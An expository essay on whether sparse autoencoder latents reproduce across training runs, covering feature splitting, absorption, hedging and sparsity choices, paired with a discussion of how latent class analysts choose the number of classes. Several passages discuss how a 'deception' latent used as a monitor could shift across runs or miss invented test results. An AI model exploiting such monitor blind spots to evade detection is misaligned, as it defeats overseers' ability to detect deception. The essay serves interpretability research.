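Two autoencoders can learn the same directions and still activate different latents on the same input. Suppose both learn the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), and that two latents may be active at once. The point (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions, each at strength 1. It is also the sum of the other two, each at a strength of about 0.75. One autoencoder could use the first pair and the other the second, and both would reconstruct the point perfectly.

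Nelson and colleagues generalise this construction in what they call an impossibility theorem. According to the theorem, there is a dictionary for which any continuous encoder that reconstructs the data to within some error, using at most *k* latents at a time, has an alternative. The alternative is also continuous and meets the same limits on error and latents, but it activates different latents on some inputs, provided that the data involve the ambiguous directions. The theorem concerns one specially built dictionary, whose directions all lie in a *k*-dimensional space. It doesn't show that trained dictionaries have this property, or that training would ever find the other encoder. Their abstract presents theory as showing that different runs are likely to give different dictionaries, but the theorem doesn't prove this, and only experiments can establish how often runs disagree.

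They also prove a positive result, which depends on the geometry of the dictionary. For any two inputs, the directions of all the latents active on either one must be nearly at right angles to one another, so that any combination of them has roughly the length that Pythagoras's theorem would give. The four directions above fail this requirement because they lie in one plane and some combinations of them cancel out completely. The classic version of the requirement, called the restricted isometry property, covers every possible combination of latents. There are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 latents from 4,096, which is too many to check. The approximate version covers only combinations that occur in the data.

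The data must also be rich enough to separate the latents. For each latent, two inputs must share that latent and no other. For any two latents, there must also be two inputs, one containing each, that share no active latents. These conditions exclude pairs like fraud and money in the earlier example, which always occur together. When latents are active together, their strengths must also vary freely rather than in fixed ratios. Nelson and colleagues first stated this last condition too weakly. They corrected it after finding the gap while using GPT-6 Astra to help put the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

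Under these conditions, two autoencoders with a small enough reconstruction error must have nearly the same directions and activity, and the disagreement shrinks to zero as the error does. For inputs of length 1 with 40 active latents, the theorem requires an error below 0.01 on every input, even when the active directions are at right angles. The paper's autoencoders, trained on a small open language model called Pythia-160M, had a typical error of about 0.4. The theorem explains what can go wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that any dictionary now in use is reproducible.

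To improve stability in practice, they modified the standard TopK autoencoder in three steps. They allowed latents to take negative values, so that one latent can do the work of two that point in opposite directions. They added a penalty that pushes jointly active directions towards right angles. Then they replaced the simple encoder with one that refines its answer over five steps. On artificial data built from 4,096 random directions, the full design was almost perfectly reproducible. The average cosine similarity of matched directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, rose from 0.61 to 0.999. The results on Pythia-160M were much less tidy:

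| Design | Squared reconstruction error | Similarity of matched directions | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Right-angle penalty added | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. With 40 latents active per token in each run, an overlap of 0.40 means the runs share about 23, and 0.63 means they share about 31. Allowing negative values accounts for the whole improvement. The penalty, which is specifically recommended on theoretical grounds, made the runs agree less on Pythia-160M, although it raised the overlap from 0.52 to 0.59 on an image model. The full design had the lowest reconstruction error in the table and the worst stability. Nelson and colleagues suspect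 that training doesn't reach the best solution. Whatever the cause, low reconstruction error isn't evidence that another run would find the same latents.

### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran the most direct test. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the outputs of one layer of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the seed. They then paired each latent in one run with a latent in the other to maximize the total cosine similarity, first using the decoder directions and then using the encoder weights, which determine when a latent is active. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

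By this test, 42% of the latents were shared. The figure was 30% for autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell only slowly as the number of runs increased.

Some of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. One was labeled as responding to abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, and a language model using that label scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where the latent was active. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to single characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1. Latents that appeared in more runs had better labels on average, but a clear, high-scoring label doesn't guarantee that another run would contain the latent.

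Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. They attribute the differences between runs to the loss function's many local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. The circle suggests another explanation, that several solutions are equally good.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that equally good solutions explain at least part of the difference between runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and up to 64 active at once. All the runs used the same data in the same order. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average reappearance rate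 was about 75%, but few latents were close to the average. About half reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and roughly a tenth in at most 5%.

Removing unstable latents affected the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much less than removing stable ones. Unstable latents were active on only 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, but Gerasimov and colleagues compensated for this by removing four times as many of them. The result makes instability less worrying for anyone who wants a general account of what a layer does. It is less reassuring for someone looking for deception, because removing a latent that was active only when the model concealed something would barely change the average loss on ordinary web text, however important the latent was on those few occasions.

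The labels of stable and unstable latents also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of labels for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. Typical unstable latents responded to words starting with "Tro" or "Div", and typical stable ones to phrases such as "no longer" or to words about peace and calm. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the labels alone. A latent with a label like "deception" therefore probably has a better than average chance of reappearing, though the study didn't test that label.

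### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents are concentrated in part of the activation space, and in nearly the same part in every run. If they were just noise, they should point in any direction. A classifier that learned to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one run did almost as well in another. The subspace that best captured the unstable directions of one run also captured those of other runs nearly as well as their own best subspaces did. But these subspaces are large. By the researchers' measure, the unstable directions effectively fill about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Subspaces of that size overlap a good deal by chance, so the overlap alone is only moderate evidence that unstable latents are more than noise.

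To test whether such a subspace could cause instability, they also generated artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known directions, of which 80 pointed freely and 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight of these directions. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 free directions almost perfectly. The latents in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs and matched the true directions poorly, although the runs agreed fairly well on the plane itself.

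Points spread evenly around a circle have no true set of four directions, but in the artificial case the 20 directions really exist and the autoencoder fails to find them. Gerasimov and colleagues could even recover some of them from the reconstruction errors, using their knowledge of how many to look for. In both cases, the latents change from run to run while the plane stays the same. So we can't tell from an unstable latent in a real model whether the model lacks discrete features there or has some that the method can't isolate. The researchers say they have shown one mechanism that can produce unstable latents, not that it produces all of them.

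When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. The older design, which uses ReLU and a penalty on activity, was far more stable than TopK at a similar number of active latents, and only 0.3% of its latents were unstable. But it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

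They had more success with pooling. They collected the directions from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often, and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. Pooling improves consistency, but it can't show that the remaining latents are correct. For example, the merged fraud-and-money latent would appear in every run, so pooling would keep it.

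### Why the figures of 42% and 75% differ

The average reappearance rate of 75% and the shared fraction of 42% measure roughly the same thing, since a 75% average rate means that about 75% of the latents would have a match in a typical second run. The figures differ because the tests for a match and the autoencoders were different.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to match and to give the same partner as the decoder directions. They required one-to-one pairs too, but this matters little because each team tried pairing with and without that rule and got nearly the same matches. The encoder requirement matters more. It makes the test stricter because two latents can have similar directions but different rules for when they are active. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026)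 helps avoid confusion by reporting both the strict measure, "shared features", and a looser one based on directions alone, "fraction paired".

The proportion of features that count as the same can depend heavily on the test. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. With 5 million activations, pairing latents by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of latents, but only 2% also reached a similarity of 0.7 on both. With 50 million, the figures were 83% and 29%, although the reconstruction was by then very close to that of the full run. Paired latents can also respond to unrelated things. In one pair with a similarity of about 0.5, one latent responded to medical words and the other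 to mathematical expressions and code.

These comparisons may overstate the agreement. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights, in which case part of the agreement comes from that shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose report a similar problem with Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders from Google DeepMind. Its developers told them that every autoencoder had the same seed, so similarities between them may not hold with different seeds.

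Paulo and Belrose also used dictionaries with at least twice as many latents as Gerasimov and colleagues did, and found that wider dictionaries overlap less. The two teams used different models and took activations from different points within the layer. Paulo and Belrose trained on eight times as much data, which should have raised their figure. Neither team applied its test to the other's dictionaries, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between the two figures each difference explains. Neither percentage is a fixed property of sparse autoencoders, and a claim that a latent "replicates" means little unless it specifies the test and the threshold.

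### What counts as the same feature

A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. In a real model, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so this is a strong resemblance, but the directions are still not identical. In the compass example, the turned directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with their nearest neighbours in the original dictionary, so a test based on directions would count all four as having reappeared, even though "north" had become "north-east".

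Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare this measure with two others. One is the similarity of activation, which asks whether two latents are active on the same inputs. If *h*ⱼ and *h*ₖ are their strengths, it is

$$\frac{\text{mean of } h_j h_k}{\sqrt{(\text{mean of } h_j^2)\times(\text{mean of } h_k^2)}}$$

with each mean taken over all inputs. The result is 0 if the latents are never active together and 1 if their strengths always keep the same ratio. For "north" and "north-east", with one latent active at a time, it is only 0.49. The other measure is causal similarity, which compares how the model's output changes when one removes each latent.

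Suvorikova and colleagues use two examples to prove that the similarity of two latents' directions places no limit on the similarity of their activations, or the reverse, even when the reconstruction is perfect. In the first, all the network's activations lie along one direction, with varying strength *z*. One latent is active for inputs with *z* up to 2, and another for those above 2. They have the same direction, so their similarity of direction is 1, but they are never active together, so their similarity of activation is 0. In the second, every network activation is an equal mixture of two directions at right angles, and each direction has its own latent. The two latents are always active together at the same strength, but their similarity of direction is 0.

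These examples involve two latents in a single dictionary, but the same idea applies to separate runs. One run could divide the inputs at *z* = 2 and another at *z* = 5. Every direction would match perfectly, but inputs with *z* between 2 and 5 would activate the strong-signal latent in the first run and the weak-signal latent in the second. If *z* measured how misleading an answer was, researchers might label the latents "mild exaggeration" and "outright deception", and the same answer could then count as outright deception in the first run and mild exaggeration in the second.

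Two latents can have nearly the same direction but opposite effects on the model's output. For example, latents with directions proportional to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, well above any threshold in use for matching latents. But if the model's later layers ignore the first coordinate and respond linearly to the second, removing one latent pushes the output in the opposite direction to removing the other. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that this can happen, but they don't show that it is common in trained models.

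Their experiments show that real matches can also be partial. They trained five small autoencoders on TinyStories-1M, a tiny model that writes children's stories. They then divided each latent's share of the total squared activity among the latents of another run in a way that kept the overall mismatch small. Two latents from different runs both responded mainly to "mom", "dad" and "my". Nearly 99% of the first latent's share went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second's share. The remaining 45% came from other latents, so it would be misleading to say either that the feature reappeared or that it didn't.

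The answer also depends on the texts. For the same five autoencoders, the average mismatch was 2.6% larger on stories about families than on stories about animals. This small difference didn't appear consistently in three larger models. More generally, weakly active latents caused a disproportionate share of the mismatch. In those larger models, the least active latents accounted for about 10% of the total but 28% to 40% of the mismatch, which agrees with what Gerasimov and colleagues found about rare latents in GPT-2.

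The right way to compare latents from two training runs depends on how they will be used. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever a "deception" latent is active will behave the same way after retraining only if the new latent is active on the same inputs. Someone who removes the latent to suppress deception needs the new one to have the same effect on the output. Two latents whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7 can still differ in either respect.

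## Is there a correct number of latent classes?

The uniqueness theorems for latent classes take the number of classes as given, so the analyst has to choose it. Analysts usually fit models with one class, two classes, three and so on, and then compare them. Fit alone can't determine the number, because an extra class never makes the best achievable fit worse. An existing class can always be split into identical halves, which leaves the fit unchanged.

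### Penalties and bootstrap tests

Analysts measure fit by the likelihood *L*, the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed answers. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) sets this against a charge for every parameter:

$$\text{BIC}=-2\ln L+m\ln N$$

Here *m* is the number of free parameters and *N* the number of respondents, and a lower value is better. With 1,418 respondents, ln *N* is about 7.26, so an added parameter lowers BIC only if it raises ln *L* by more than 3.63. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and a variant called AIC3 have the same form but replace ln *N* with constants, 2 for AIC and 3 for AIC3. In samples of any usual size these penalties are smaller than BIC's, so a smaller improvement in fit is enough to justify an extra class.

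The bootstrap likelihood ratio test compares *K* classes with *K* + 1. The analyst fits both models and records the improvement in fit, which is twice the difference in ln *L*. Some improvement is expected even if only *K* classes exist, because the extra class can fit chance patterns in the sample. The usual chi-square tables don't show how much improvement to expect by chance, because mixtures violate their assumptions. So the software generates perhaps a hundred artificial samples from the fitted *K*-class model, fits both models to each, and records those improvements too. If fewer than 5% of them are at least as large as the improvement on the real data, the analyst rejects *K* classes and then compares *K* + 1 with *K* + 2.

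Researchers can check these methods on artificial data, where they set the true number of classes. *Deciding on the Number of Classes in Latent Class Analysis* (Nylund, Asparouhov and Muthén, 2007) did this for three types of mixture model, with samples of 200, 500 and 1,000. BIC performed best among the information criteria, and the bootstrap test was very consistent across the models.

Whether standard methods find the correct number of classes depends a good deal on how far apart the classes are. In simulations with five classes in a row, where neighbours differ by 0.8 standard deviations on each of 15 continuous items, BIC selects five classes over four or six in 1% of samples of 250 people, 60% of samples of 500 and every sample of 1,000. If neighbours differ by only 0.2 or 0.5 standard deviations, none of seven common methods, including the bootstrap test, is adequate at any of these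 sample sizes, and BIC almost always selects too few classes. *Is adding more indicators to a latent class analysis beneficial or detrimental?* reports a similarly poor result from Steinley and Brusco, who found that fit indices chose the right number of clusters only 42% of the time with 1,000 cases.

### Four kinds of older internet user

With real respondents, nobody knows the answer in advance. van Boekel, Peek and Luijkx (2017), in *Diversity in Older Adults’ Use of the Internet*, analysed 1,418 Dutch internet users aged 65 and over. Each had said whether they ever spent time on 12 online activities, such as email, banking and games. The fitted models compare as follows:

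| Classes | Parameters | ln *L* | BIC | AIC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −9040.5 | 18168.0 | 18116.9 |
| 2 | 25 | −8380.1 | 16941.7 | 16835.3 |
| 3 | 38 | −8182.3 | 16640.4 | 16478.6 |
| 4 | 51 | −8116.4 | 16602.9 | 16385.8 |
| 5 | 64 | −8076.2 | 16616.7 | 16344.3 |
| 6 | 77 | −8040.6 | 16639.9 | 16312.1 |
| 7 | 90 | −8014.3 | 16681.6 | 16298.5 |
| 4, with four linked pairs of activities | 55 | −8039.7 | 16478.5 | 16244.4 |

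The researchers chose four classes because the four-class model had the lowest BIC among the plain models. They named the classes "practical users" (37% of the sample), who mainly bank, shop and look things up; "minimizers" (32%), who do the least; "maximizers" (18%), who do a bit of everything; and "social users" (13%), who prefer social media and games. Even if the model is right, it will put about 15% of respondents in the wrong class.

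The study also used AIC3, which is still falling at seven classes, so by that criterion there are at least seven types of older internet user.

The BIC result of four classes is also less secure than it looks, because it depends on the sample size. A fifth class lowers −2 ln *L* by 80.5, but the penalty for its 13 parameters is 94.3, so BIC is higher with five classes than with four. The improvement grows in proportion to the sample size, while the penalty grows only with its logarithm. If 1,800 people had answered in the same proportions, the improvement would have been 102.2 and the penalty 97.4, and BIC would have been lowest at five, adding a "type" without any change in how older people use the internet.

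The model in the last row of the table relaxes local independence, the assumption that answers are unrelated within a class. Some pairs of answers were still correlated within the four classes, so van Boekel and colleagues let four pairs of activities depend on each other directly: email and searching for information, searching and comparing products, online news and newsgroups, and online news and online films or television. This added four parameters and lowered BIC by 124, whereas BIC varies by only 37 across the plain models with three to six classes.

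The linked model also has almost the same likelihood as the plain model with six classes, using 22 fewer parameters. Linking a few activities that naturally go together, such as searching the web and comparing products, therefore improves the fit about as much as adding two more types of person. BIC clearly favours the links, but the study reports them only for four classes, so it doesn't show that four is the right number once the links are included. Three classes with the same links would have matched the linked model's BIC if the links had raised ln *L* by 95, compared with 77 for four classes. This is quite possible, since three classes leave more correlation for the links to account for.

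Other researchers have faced the same disagreement and settled it in different ways. *Identifying Student Subgroups as a Function of School Level Attributes* used four classes, the number BIC favoured, although AIC favoured six and a more conservative criterion favoured three. In *Digital-Use/Efficiency Phenotypes Versus Professional Role in Explaining Perceived Digital Benefit*, which had 161 respondents, BIC favoured two classes and sample-size-adjusted BIC favoured four. The study kept three, partly because the third profile was distinct, and described the three-class model as an exploratory working model. *Exploring associations between early substance use and longitudinal socio-occupational functioning* found that three classes fitted best but used two, partly because its research question was about early and late starters.

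These decisions are defensible, and the researchers explain them openly. But a reader who later sees only the class names will not know that another criterion would have given a different list.

### One population, several classes

A more basic problem is that several classes can appear optimal even when the data come from a single population. The psychologists Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran showed this in 2003 for growth mixture models, which sort people into classes by how some measurement, such as a child's aggression, changes over time. The standard version assumes that measurements are normally distributed within each class, and the extra classes can appear when the measurements are not normal.

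A normal curve is symmetric, so it can't closely fit a distribution with a long tail on one side. Two normal curves can fit it much better, with a large one covering most of the people and a small one covering the tail. The better fit improves the BIC, but the "class" in the tail consists of people from the same population who happen to have high scores.

Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues (2020), in *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*, used Bauer and Curran's model to generate artificial people with five measurements each, all from one group. For each condition they drew 500 samples and counted how often the standard model preferred two classes to one:

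| People per sample | No skew: BIC / bootstrap | Skewness 1: BIC / bootstrap | Skewness 1.6: BIC / bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% / 3% | 68% / 3% | 32% / 2% |
| 200 | 9% / 3% | 9% / 2% | 15% / 4% |
| 800 | 3% / 3% | 15% / 14% | 41% / 41% |
| 3,200 | 0% / 3% | 86% / 94% | 100% / 100% |

A larger sample eliminates BIC's errors only if the normality assumption holds; otherwise, it eventually makes both methods almost certain to be wrong. Skewness of this size is common in social science data, according to Guerra-Peña and colleagues, and would not normally worry an applied researcher.

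With a model whose classes can themselves be skewed and heavy-tailed, BIC never chose two classes in any condition. That is an improvement, but the difficulty is now choosing the shape of the classes. For the reading scores of 3,856 children, BIC favoured four classes with the skewed, heavy-tailed shape, five with the normal shape, and six with either of two others. Comparing BIC across shapes doesn't reliably give the right number either. For the reading scores, one of the six-class models had the lowest BIC. In the largest skewed samples of simulated people, a two-class model had the lowest average BIC, even though there was only one group.

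Even the scale of measurement can affect which classes a model finds. *Identifying typical trajectories in longitudinal data* modelled changes in body mass index, then refitted the models to its logarithm because the original values were skewed. The largest class kept nearly the same trajectory but fell from 88% of the sample to 75%, and the smaller classes were different.

Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved a general result of this kind. They consider an analyst who gives every possible number of components (the mixture's classes) some prior probability and updates it as data arrive. Suppose that the assumed shape of the components is slightly wrong. No finite number of them then reproduces the true distribution exactly, although a large enough number can come as close as one likes. Under mild conditions,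 which normal components satisfy,

$$P(k\mid x_1,\dots,x_N)\to 0\quad\text{as }N\to\infty,\ \text{for every finite }k$$

The proof first shows that, as the data accumulate, the probability concentrates on mixtures ever closer to the true distribution. But mixtures with at most *k* components all stay at least some fixed distance from it, so enough data will rule them out. This is true whether *k* is four or forty, though forty takes more data. Cai and colleagues saw the effect in gene expression data from mouse brain cells and from lung tissue. The estimated number of components looked settled at any one sample size, but it rose with more data. Setting an upper limit on the number helps little, because the estimate then typically rises to the limit.

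The theorem doesn't cover questionnaires with yes/no answers, because a finite number of classes can reproduce any table of such answers. The number of classes therefore can't grow forever, but it can still grow with the sample, as it would have in the Dutch study.

A true number of classes can still exist. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) gives the example of an electrode that picks up several neurons at once. The number of neurons is definite, but researchers usually don't know the shape of the signals each one contributes, so their estimate of the number can be wrong.

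### Real groups and slices of a curve

A mixture model can describe groups that exist, or it can approximate a smooth curve in a few steps, as the bars of a histogram do, and the calculation is the same in both cases. *Factors Affecting the Adequacy and Preferability of Semiparametric Groups-Based Approximations* (Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer, 2012) discusses this for a popular model of trajectories. Daniel Nagin, who helped develop the model, wrote with Richard Tremblay in 2001 that the existence of distinct groups was "unlikely to be strictly correct" and that the groups were meant to approximate a continuous process. But Sterba and colleagues note that researchers often want to read the classes as literal subpopulations, and the names encourage this reading. Their example sorts children's behaviour problems into six classes, with illustrative labels such as "chronic", "low-stable" and "high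 declining".

The shapes of the fitted classes are a poor guide to whether people fall into distinct groups or differ only by degree. Sterba and colleagues fitted classes to simulated people who differed only by degree. When people differed only in their starting level, the classes appeared as similar lines at different heights. When they also differed in their rate of change, the lines could cross. When they differed in acceleration as well, the classes looked like qualitatively different types, although each person was a point on three continuous scales. Existing statistical criteria also distinguish discrete from continuous differences only under relatively narrow conditions, according to Sterba and Bauer (2014).

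In one of several replies to Bauer and Curran's article, Bengt Muthén, a co-author of the 2007 simulation study, argued that analysts should not rely on fit alone. They should also make substantive checks, such as whether the classes differ in their causes and later outcomes as theory predicts. Such checks can expose weak classes. The four classes of internet user differed moderately in age and in hours spent online, but only slightly in psychological well-being and health, and they showed no clear difference in loneliness. The difference in hours is hardly independent support for the classes, since people who do more things online will spend more time there.

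However, passing such a check would not show that the classes are real. If doctors divide patients at an arbitrary level of blood pressure, those above it will have more strokes than those below, even if the risk rises smoothly and there are not two distinct kinds of patient. Bauer and Curran made essentially this point in their response, arguing that a false structure may predict outcomes without explaining them. A more demanding test for the internet users would be whether the four classes predict anything that a count of each person's activities does not.

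Robert Cudeck and Susan Henly argued that there are no true models to discover, so it makes little sense to accuse an analyst of finding too many classes. This is persuasive when the classes serve as a summary. Van Boekel and colleagues hoped that their classes would help designers fit online health services to different users, and four readable profiles may do that better than seven, whichever number has the better AIC3. The argument is much less persuasive when someone claims that "chronic" children have a separate condition with its own cause, because that is a claim about the children and can be false even if the summary is useful.

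### Categories or dimensions?

Psychologists have a separate set of methods, called taxometrics, for testing whether people differ in kind or in degree. One of them is MAMBAC, short for "mean above minus below a cut". To apply it to depression, a researcher could rank people by how badly they sleep, cut the ranking at some point, and subtract the average low-mood score of those below the cut from that of those above, then repeat this for every possible cut. If there are two distinct groups, the difference peaks near the cut that best separates them, whereas a continuum should produce no such peak.

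Real curves are noisy, and for years researchers judged them mostly by eye. They now usually simulate data with two categories and data with a single dimension, run the same procedure on both, and see which curve the real one resembles. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms*, which applied the method to four surveys of German adolescents, gives the index as

$$\text{CCFI}=\frac{d_{\text{dim}}}{d_{\text{dim}}+d_{\text{cat}}}$$

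where *d* is the typical distance between the real curve and the simulated one. If the real curve is 0.02 from the dimensional simulation and 0.06 from the categorical one, the index is 0.25, which favours a dimension. Researchers treat values from 0.45 to 0.55 as ambiguous. Both simulations copy the skewness of the real data, which is meant to prevent a long tail from passing for a category, the error that misled BIC in the growth models.

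*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) collected 317 findings that used this index. About 76% favoured a dimension, 17% favoured categories and 8% were ambiguous. None of the 17 areas compared showed clear overall support for categories, and mental disorders were no more likely to be categorical than normal variation in personality. The best candidates for real categories were alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder, problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and pedophilia. Among 185 findings that did not use the index, 58% favoured categories. The gap remained after adjusting for differences in subject matter, so Haslam and colleagues suspect that many of the older categories were spurious.

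Taxometric methods test for a single boundary, so we can't use them to decide between three classes and four. They do give us reason to be suspicious when a latent class analysis divides a psychological attribute into several types. The classes of Dutch internet users, for example, may be positions on continuous scales. Minimizers and maximizers, who together make up half the sample, look like the two ends of a scale of how much a person does online. The contrast between practical and social users could be another scale.

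The way researchers gather a sample can also create a category. If they combine two groups chosen for being different, such as hospital patients and healthy students, the data will contain two clusters even if the symptoms vary continuously in the population. Haslam and colleagues checked every study for samples of this kind. Interpretability researchers create a similar sample when they train a probe only on plainly deceptive and plainly honest transcripts. The activations may then form two well-separated clusters, but this would not be evidence that deception is all-or-nothing inside the model, because the researchers left out the intermediate cases.

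## How do dictionary size and sparsity change the features found?

Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder chooses its width and its L0, the average number of latents active on a token, whereas a latent class analyst chooses only the number of classes. TopK designs set L0 directly, while designs with a sparsity penalty adjust it through the penalty's strength. Width and L0 both affect which concepts get a latent and what each latent responds to.

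### Splitting

When researchers widen a dictionary, several narrow latents often replace a broad one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case in which a small dictionary had one latent for base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Splitting can be harmless when the narrower latents are still easy to recognise, and some purposes call for the finer division. For example, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports separate latents for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L".

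Suvorikova and colleagues give an idealised model of a split. One dictionary has a single latent whose strength *z* varies from input to input. The other splits the inputs among several latents with the same direction, each with strength *z* on its own inputs and 0 elsewhere. If a fragment accounts for a share *s* of the original latent's total squared activity, its activation similarity to the original is √*s*. This is 0.71 for each of two equal fragments, but only 0.29 for each of twelve. A search for a single latent with a similarity of at least 0.7 would miss all twelve, even though together they reproduce the original exactly.

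Splitting has no benefit in this model, because the fragments share one direction and reconstruct nothing that the original feature didn't. Real fragments usually have different directions, each combining the general concept with something more specific, which can make the reconstruction sparser.

### Absorption

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction **s** and the word "short" by a direction **w**, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation on most S words then contains **s** and on "short" it is **s** + **w**. Two dictionaries reconstruct this equally well:

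| | Latent for S | Latent for "short" | Active on "short" | Sparsity penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | **s**, active on all S words | **w** | both, at strength 1 | 2 |
| Absorbed | **s**, inactive on "short" | (**s** + **w**)/√2 | only the latent for "short", at strength 1.41 | 1.41 |

The encoder can produce the second pattern if the S latent's encoder weights are **s** − **w**, which give it a strength of 1 on an activation of **s** and 0 on **s** + **w**. Training favors this dictionary because it needs one active latent instead of two to represent **s** + **w**. The S latent then stays inactive on some inputs that its label covers, which Chanin and colleagues call absorption. It arises when one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". In their artificial data, a sparse autoencoder recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently,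 but absorption appeared once one feature occurred only with another.

They found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B, using prompts that ask for the first letter of a word. In one public dictionary for the model's layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a good detector of words that start with S, but it is inactive on "short". Instead, latent 1085 is active, which responds to variants of "short". Latent 1085's direction is only about a fifth as similar as latent 6510's to the S direction found by a probe. But it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does when active, so it contributes about as much of the S direction. Removing latent 1085 hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent. This effect was no longer significant when the researchers took the S direction out of latent 1085 before removing it. The model was therefore using the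 information that "short" starts with S, which the dictionary had represented in latent 1085 instead of latent 6510.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent clearly dominates. None of the dictionaries recognised first letters as well as a simple probe did.

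Comparisons between dictionaries can easily miss absorption. In Suvorikova and colleagues' model, a fraction φ of the general latent's squared activity falls on inputs where the specific feature is also present. Their matching method assigns that fraction to the absorbing latent and the remaining 1 − φ to the new general latent. The activation similarity between the old and new general latents is therefore √(1 − φ), so a general latent could lose half its squared activity and still score 0.71. Absorption can thus leave a large gap in a latent that seems unchanged. Splitting can cause the opposite error, making a concept seem to have disappeared when the fragments still cover it.

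A latent labelled "deception" may be inactive on invented test results if they are common enough in the training text to get their own latent. Reading the deception latent's top examples wouldn't reveal this gap, because they include only texts on which it is active.

### Too few latents

Researchers can reduce absorption by using a narrower dictionary, but this mixes correlated features in the same latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a dictionary is too narrow to give a feature its own latent, the latents for correlated features include part of that feature's direction.

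A dictionary with too few latents can learn a mixture of features instead of separate ones. Suppose a dictionary has one latent, and 30% of inputs contain only a general feature, 10% contain both the general feature and a specific one, and the rest contain neither. The two features have perpendicular directions of length 1. If the latent points exactly along the general feature, it misses the specific one every time, and the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees towards the specific feature lowers the error to 0.07. Minimizing the error therefore produces a mixture rather than a clean latent for either feature. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because the mixed latent is active on the same inputs as a clean latent for the general feature.

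To look for such mixing in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to trained dictionaries, continued training, and measured how far the old latents moved along the new directions. Movement beyond what random directions would produce suggests that the old latents had contained parts of the new ones. The effect was much larger in narrow dictionaries but still present at 65,536 latents, the widest they tried. In a separate test, they added one latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to respond to style sheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use.

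### How many latents should be active?

Setting L0 too low has a similar effect. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated artificial activations from five features, with two present in each on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they started another autoencoder from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, training moved it away until its latents mixed correlated features. If two features tended to exclude each other, the latent for one acquired a negative amount of the other.

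With 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, an L0 of 5 corrupted every latent, while an L0 of 18 left many of them correct. The dictionary trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Researchers often compare designs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which here would lead them to choose the incorrect dictionary.

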